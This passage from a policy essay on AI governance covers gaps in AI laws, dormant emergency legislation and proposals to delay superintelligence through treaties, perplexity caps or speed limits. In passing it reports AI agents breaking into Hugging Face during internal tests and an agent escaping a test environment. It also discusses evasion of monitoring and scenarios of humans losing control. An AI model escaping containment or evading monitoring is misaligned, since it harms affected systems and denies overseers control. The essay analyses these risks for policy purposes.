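All of these deal mainly with visibility, and Chan and colleagues think existing reporting rules still don't show governments enough. Some rules don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research, and others don't specify which figures companies must report. California's law has the second problem. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but it doesn't require them to report the share of research that AI performs or how fast it is improving. Two companies could therefore both comply with the law but send reports that can't be compared.

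The American executive order concentrates on the weeks before release. This helps officials prepare for a model that criminals might misuse, but by then the model may have spent months doing research inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in internal tests, so giving officials access in the weeks before release would not have prevented the attack.

Illinois's audits are the strongest check in the three state laws, but they may start too late. If Todd's extrapolation is right, AI could be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research before the first audit is due. The extrapolation may well be wrong, but the state could cheaply reduce the risk by asking companies for a trial audit in 2027.

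The EU comes closest to the second priority, control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. Like the American measures, the Act therefore leaves a gap before release, but it gives officials much more power once a model is on the market.

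None of the five does much for adaptation. They don't pay for vaccine factories, retraining or stronger hospital computer systems. Those depend on ordinary budgets, which legislatures usually set a year at a time.

The American government can also act quickly without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order says it does not create one. A government in an emergency will use whatever powers it has. If legislators haven't written rules for emergencies, companies can't know what standard they must meet, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating all companies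 alike.

### Passing laws before they are needed

The main obstacle to better laws is how slowly governments act. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. Amodei accepts that this slowness is often justified, because governments have dangerous powers and should not use them hastily.

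The essay also explains why Anthropic didn't push for strict rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, and it feared that a detailed law would burden companies while missing the real risks. It supported transparency laws instead, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, modelled on those for aircraft. Companies would have to submit their most advanced models for testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic has an interest in the details because it and its competitors would have to comply with them.

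This history suggests that legislators who act early may aim a law badly, while waiting may mean acting after the damage is done. They can avoid much of this problem by separating the parts of a law that depend on technical details from the parts that don't. Long before anyone knows which tests a model should pass, they can create and staff an agency, give it the right to demand information, and decide who may order a pause and for how long. The agency can write the tests later. Legislators can also pass emergency measures that stay dormant until triggered.

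Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and another six months to hire the people to enforce it. Suppose also that clear warning signs appear nine months before the danger. If the government starts when it sees the signs, it will be ready 21 months too late. If it already has the law and staff in place, and activating them takes one month, it will be ready eight months early.

Governments already pass laws that take effect only when a set condition is met. Since 1970, an American law has given unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state rises past a certain level, without a new vote in Congress. Under the basic rule, the unemployment rate among insured workers must be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. The comparison with earlier years worked badly after the 2008 financial crisis. By late 2010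 unemployment was still very high but no longer rising, so the extra benefits were about to stop in many states, and Congress had to change the rule to allow a comparison with three years earlier. A similar rule for jobs lost to AI should depend on how high unemployment is, as well as how fast it is growing, because people whose occupations have disappeared may need help for a long time.

A government can also keep a draft law ready. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials drafted a bill for an influenza outbreak, and the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 drew on it. Parliament passed the Act in six days, which left very little time for scrutiny. That is a good reason to publish and debate an emergency AI bill before it is needed.

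The EU uses another method, a threshold that the Commission can change without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the Commission changes this number, the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. This is much faster than ordinary legislation, but in the fastest case in the table of *r*, AI software would eventually double in quality twice within three months.

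Prepared powers are useful only if officials are willing to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as a model, already had the power to ground dangerous aircraft in 2019. But when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed that March, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, the agency took three days to ground the aircraft. Most other countries had already acted by then. The agency had also relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by depending on companies to evaluate their own models.

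Preparations also decay if nobody maintains them. The American government handed out about 85 million protective masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. An AI emergency plan would go out of date faster than masks do. The agency responsible should rehearse the plan at least once a year with the companies and data centres involved and report to the legislature on what went wrong.

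A dormant law also gives companies a reason to stay just below the trigger. If new duties began when AI led half of a company's research, a manager could describe some AI-led work as collaboration. A regulator can make this harder by having outsiders check a sample of the work and by using several measures at once, such as the automated share of research, the pace of progress and the computing power that AI researchers use.

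A government may instead see the trigger and do nothing, as governments mostly did after earlier milestones. Legislators can decide what happens in that case. For example, a law could give the agency 30 days after a trigger to publish a decision and its reasons. If the agency missed the deadline, modest measures would begin automatically, such as monthly reports to the regulator and independent inspectors inside the company. These would end after six months unless the legislature renewed them. Officials could still decide that the alarm was false, but they would have to say so in public.

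## Delaying superintelligence as a form of preparation

Governments that train inspectors or draft emergency bills usually take the arrival date of superintelligence as given and try to be ready by then. But superintelligence will come only if people build it, so governments and companies could instead try to set the date. They could hold AI development back until the inspectors are ready, so that they would no longer have to guess how long they have.

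Hardly anyone can delay superintelligence alone, because a company that holds back for longer than its lead lets its closest rival build it first. Countries have the same problem, though their leads may be longer. The main proposals for delay therefore depend on agreements, and they differ in what they would restrict, for how long, and who would check compliance.

### Plan A: a delay until 2040

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), whose six authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but this one is a recommendation, called Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but the two countries make a deal in 2029 and it arrives in 2040.

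The deal in Plan A bans runaway intelligence explosions. Companies must publish all their AI research so that every government can see what is happening and enforce limits. Publication also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a secret lead to exploit. The countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, calls a joint regulatory regime its linchpin.

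The economy would still change quickly during the delay. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, it would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A government that signed such a deal would need plans for mass unemployment as much as one that didn't.

The AI Futures Project's case for Plan A assumes that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, that the winner of the race won't have much of a lead, and that it won't slow down on its own to reduce the risk. If the race continues, the group expects humans to lose control. Even if a company aligned its AI, a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could effectively take over the world. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or power to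 stay spread out, has much less reason to want the deal.

The group admits that its scenario succeeds "only in the nick of time", and it discusses covert AI projects and the decline of the deal in separate supplements. The date of the deal is also a weakness. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI would match top experts before January 2029, which is before the two countries sign the deal. The group chose 2029 because the scenario needed specific dates, and it would like a similar deal soon.

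Its method is useful even to people who reject the plan. The group thinks most AI policies turn out not to work when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story of their success, and it wants others to test their proposals this way. Writing such a story can reveal a missing step, but not how likely the whole sequence is. If a deal needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, all five will go right only about a third of the time.

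### Prohibition

Others want governments to ban superintelligence. Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban, like the indefinite pause Elmore wants, has the advantage of not depending on a forecast.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty to delay it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances but keep the AI applications they already have. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds it. The coalition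 would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is a good argument against a halt by democracies alone, but a weak one against a treaty that also binds China. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a treaty is possible.

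A ban also needs some way to end. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically enhanced geniuses have worked out how to do it safely. An enhanced child born in 2030 would be unlikely to start research before the 2050s, so the treaty would have to survive several changes of government in every country it depends on.

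### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more flexible approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The timing for passing the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

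Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 (a loss of 0.99), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 2.1 (a loss of 0.76).

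Limits on AI are usually based on computing power, but a company that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model with the same chips. A limit based on perplexity would account for that improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra considers perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of limit. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

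Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own curve on 4 December and argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Four OpenAI models show why. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
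| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train models to a loss below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't account for.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company can change its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Developers normally want the lowest loss possible, but one near the limit could raise its loss slightly by leaving out training material that resembles the test. Companies also can't compare their scores, because each uses its own private code as the test. Most worryingly, a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including general capability,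 the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

There are strong objections to using perplexity alone to limit how far AI may exceed people. Perplexity has no obvious human level. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next word worse than even fairly small language models do. Also, nobody can say in advance what a model with a given score will be able to do. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve.

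The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal won't delay anything until someone specifies the first limit.

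Amodei prefers to limit the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, and finally democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he added that a law should include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit does not require knowing which level of ability is dangerous, but it still requires a way to measure progress, so it has many of the same problems.

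### What waiting costs

If superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during the operation, but waiting is also dangerous.

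His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

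Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In a stripped-down version of his model, the best moment to launch is when

*sP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

*P* is the risk from launching at that moment, and *s* is the rate at which research reduces it. *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The left side is the gain from another year of research, and the right side is the loss from another year of ordinary deaths. The table shows the best delay if an immediate launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone.

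| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

An early launch makes more sense when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own calculations, where the best delay is usually less than ten years. In his basic model, caring less about the distant future makes the best delay longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes it shorter, probably because the old and sick have the least time to wait. In many cases, the best strategy in his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

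Each year of waiting would lead to fewer than 62 million additional deaths if weaker AI could deliver some of the benefits of superintelligence. If weaker AI raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best delay in the 10% row would grow from 9.4 years to 12.7. New treatments also have to go through clinical trials, so launching a year earlier would not save everyone who would otherwise have died that year.

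The model's biggest limitation is that it counts only people alive now, giving no weight to the generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Suppose instead that a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. With the same 50% starting risk, falling by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, four times as long. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this kind of model. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing each year by a percentage equal to the yearly risk from other disasters.

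Even people who care only about the living may reject Bostrom's numbers. Many parents want their children to have children, and would not accept a considerable chance of human extinction in return for a small chance of living 1,400 years. The average also obscures individual differences, because a 20-year-old has far more to lose from an early launch than somebody with a terminal illness. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said the paper's assumptions made it almost irrelevant to policy, but expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that the paper mostly favours rushing, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

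Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view of ethics all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. The paper is most useful as a correction to proposals that assume delay does no harm. It also helps people who disagree about values see how much they disagree about policy. For example, if risk fell by 10% a year, both planners would refuse to launch today, and their decisions would differ only after about nine years.

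### Defection and secret projects

An agreement to delay superintelligence has to hold even if some countries would like to break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could each post inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Compliance with an AI agreement would be only partly verifiable. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city and its chips come from very few factories, but research is much easier to conceal.

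Open research makes secret projects more dangerous as a delay goes on. Suppose someone hides 1% of the world's AI computing power, and published research halves the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After a little under seven years, the hidden 1% can do what all the world's chips could do at the start. After ten years, 0.1% is enough. Inspectors on Plan A's schedule would therefore have to find ever smaller projects for the agreement to last. This is a strong argument for Scher and colleagues' proposal to restrict research as well as chips, although policing what scientists think and write is much more intrusive than counting chips. Some people who have discussed Plan A would prefer to restrict the supply of chips heavily, let research continue, and accept slower progress. One of them guesses that this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

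Binder's model suggests that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept more risk than is good for humanity. Better safety techniques could tempt a selfish leader to launch earlier, so an agreement to share those techniques should also restrain the recipients.

The political conditions for a deal are currently poor. In late September, President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The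 Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

The White House and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. It will at least give both countries officials who know whom to call when they want a larger agreement, though it doesn't slow AI development. The next American president, who takes office in January 2029, would also be responsible for Plan A's deal.

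### Who would control the pace

A delay gives power to whoever decides when it ends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A limit at today's level would benefit the leading company because its rivals would have to stop before catching up.

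If governments could stop every large training run on Earth, they would be very powerful, and officials could use that power to supply their own military with AI that nobody else is allowed to have. Plan A tries to prevent this by making research public and spreading advanced AI across many companies. That protects against a single winner, but it also increases the number of groups that could break the agreement. A ban would leave fewer groups to monitor, but it would give more power to whoever enforces it.

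Racing concentrates power too. The AI Futures Project expects that even if the winner aligned its AI, very few people, perhaps only one, would control it. The fair comparison is between an authority that legislatures and courts can restrain and whoever wins the race. An authority that several rival countries share and that has to publish its decisions looks safer than the winner, but one that answers to a single president may not be.

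### When extra time helps

In 2023, Amodei opposed proposals for a pause because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He now thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

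A delay helps only if people use it to prepare, and some dangers grow in the meantime. Secret projects need fewer chips every year, and signatories may lose interest in the agreement. If the agreement caps training but lets factories keep producing chips, a country that leaves it can build a far larger model than anyone could have built at the start. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years.

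Another year of delay reduces the overall risk if

fall in the launch risk > *b* × (*q* − *P*′)

*P*′ is the risk of a planned launch after the extra year, *b* is the chance that the agreement breaks down during that year, and *q* is the risk if it breaks down and everyone races. Suppose a planned launch today has a 40% risk of catastrophe, a year of preparation would reduce that to 36%, and a breakdown would raise it to 60%. Waiting then reduces the overall risk if the chance of a breakdown that year is below about 17%. If nobody uses the year to prepare, the risk of a planned launch stays at 40%, and any chance of a breakdown makes waiting riskier than launching today.

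The case for waiting also weakens as preparation succeeds. Once the launch risk falls to 10%, another year with the same proportional improvement lowers it only to 9%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 2%. If the aim is to minimise this risk, a delay should therefore end when the agreement is becoming fragile faster than research is making a launch safer. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and officials who want to launch can always claim that the agreement is about to collapse.

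How a delay ends matters almost as much as how long it lasts. A fixed date such as 2040 is easy to verify, but governments may waste the early years and find in 2039 that little has changed. Ending the delay only when a condition is met, such as reliable monitoring of AI systems, rewards the people who do the work, but companies will argue that they have met the condition and opponents will argue that nobody ever can. An agreement could combine the two by setting an earliest date, naming the safeguards that must exist by then, and requiring each country to report every year on what it has built and funded. If there is no progress on alignment research, vaccine factories or inspector training after two years, the signatories will know that they are using up the delay without becoming safer.
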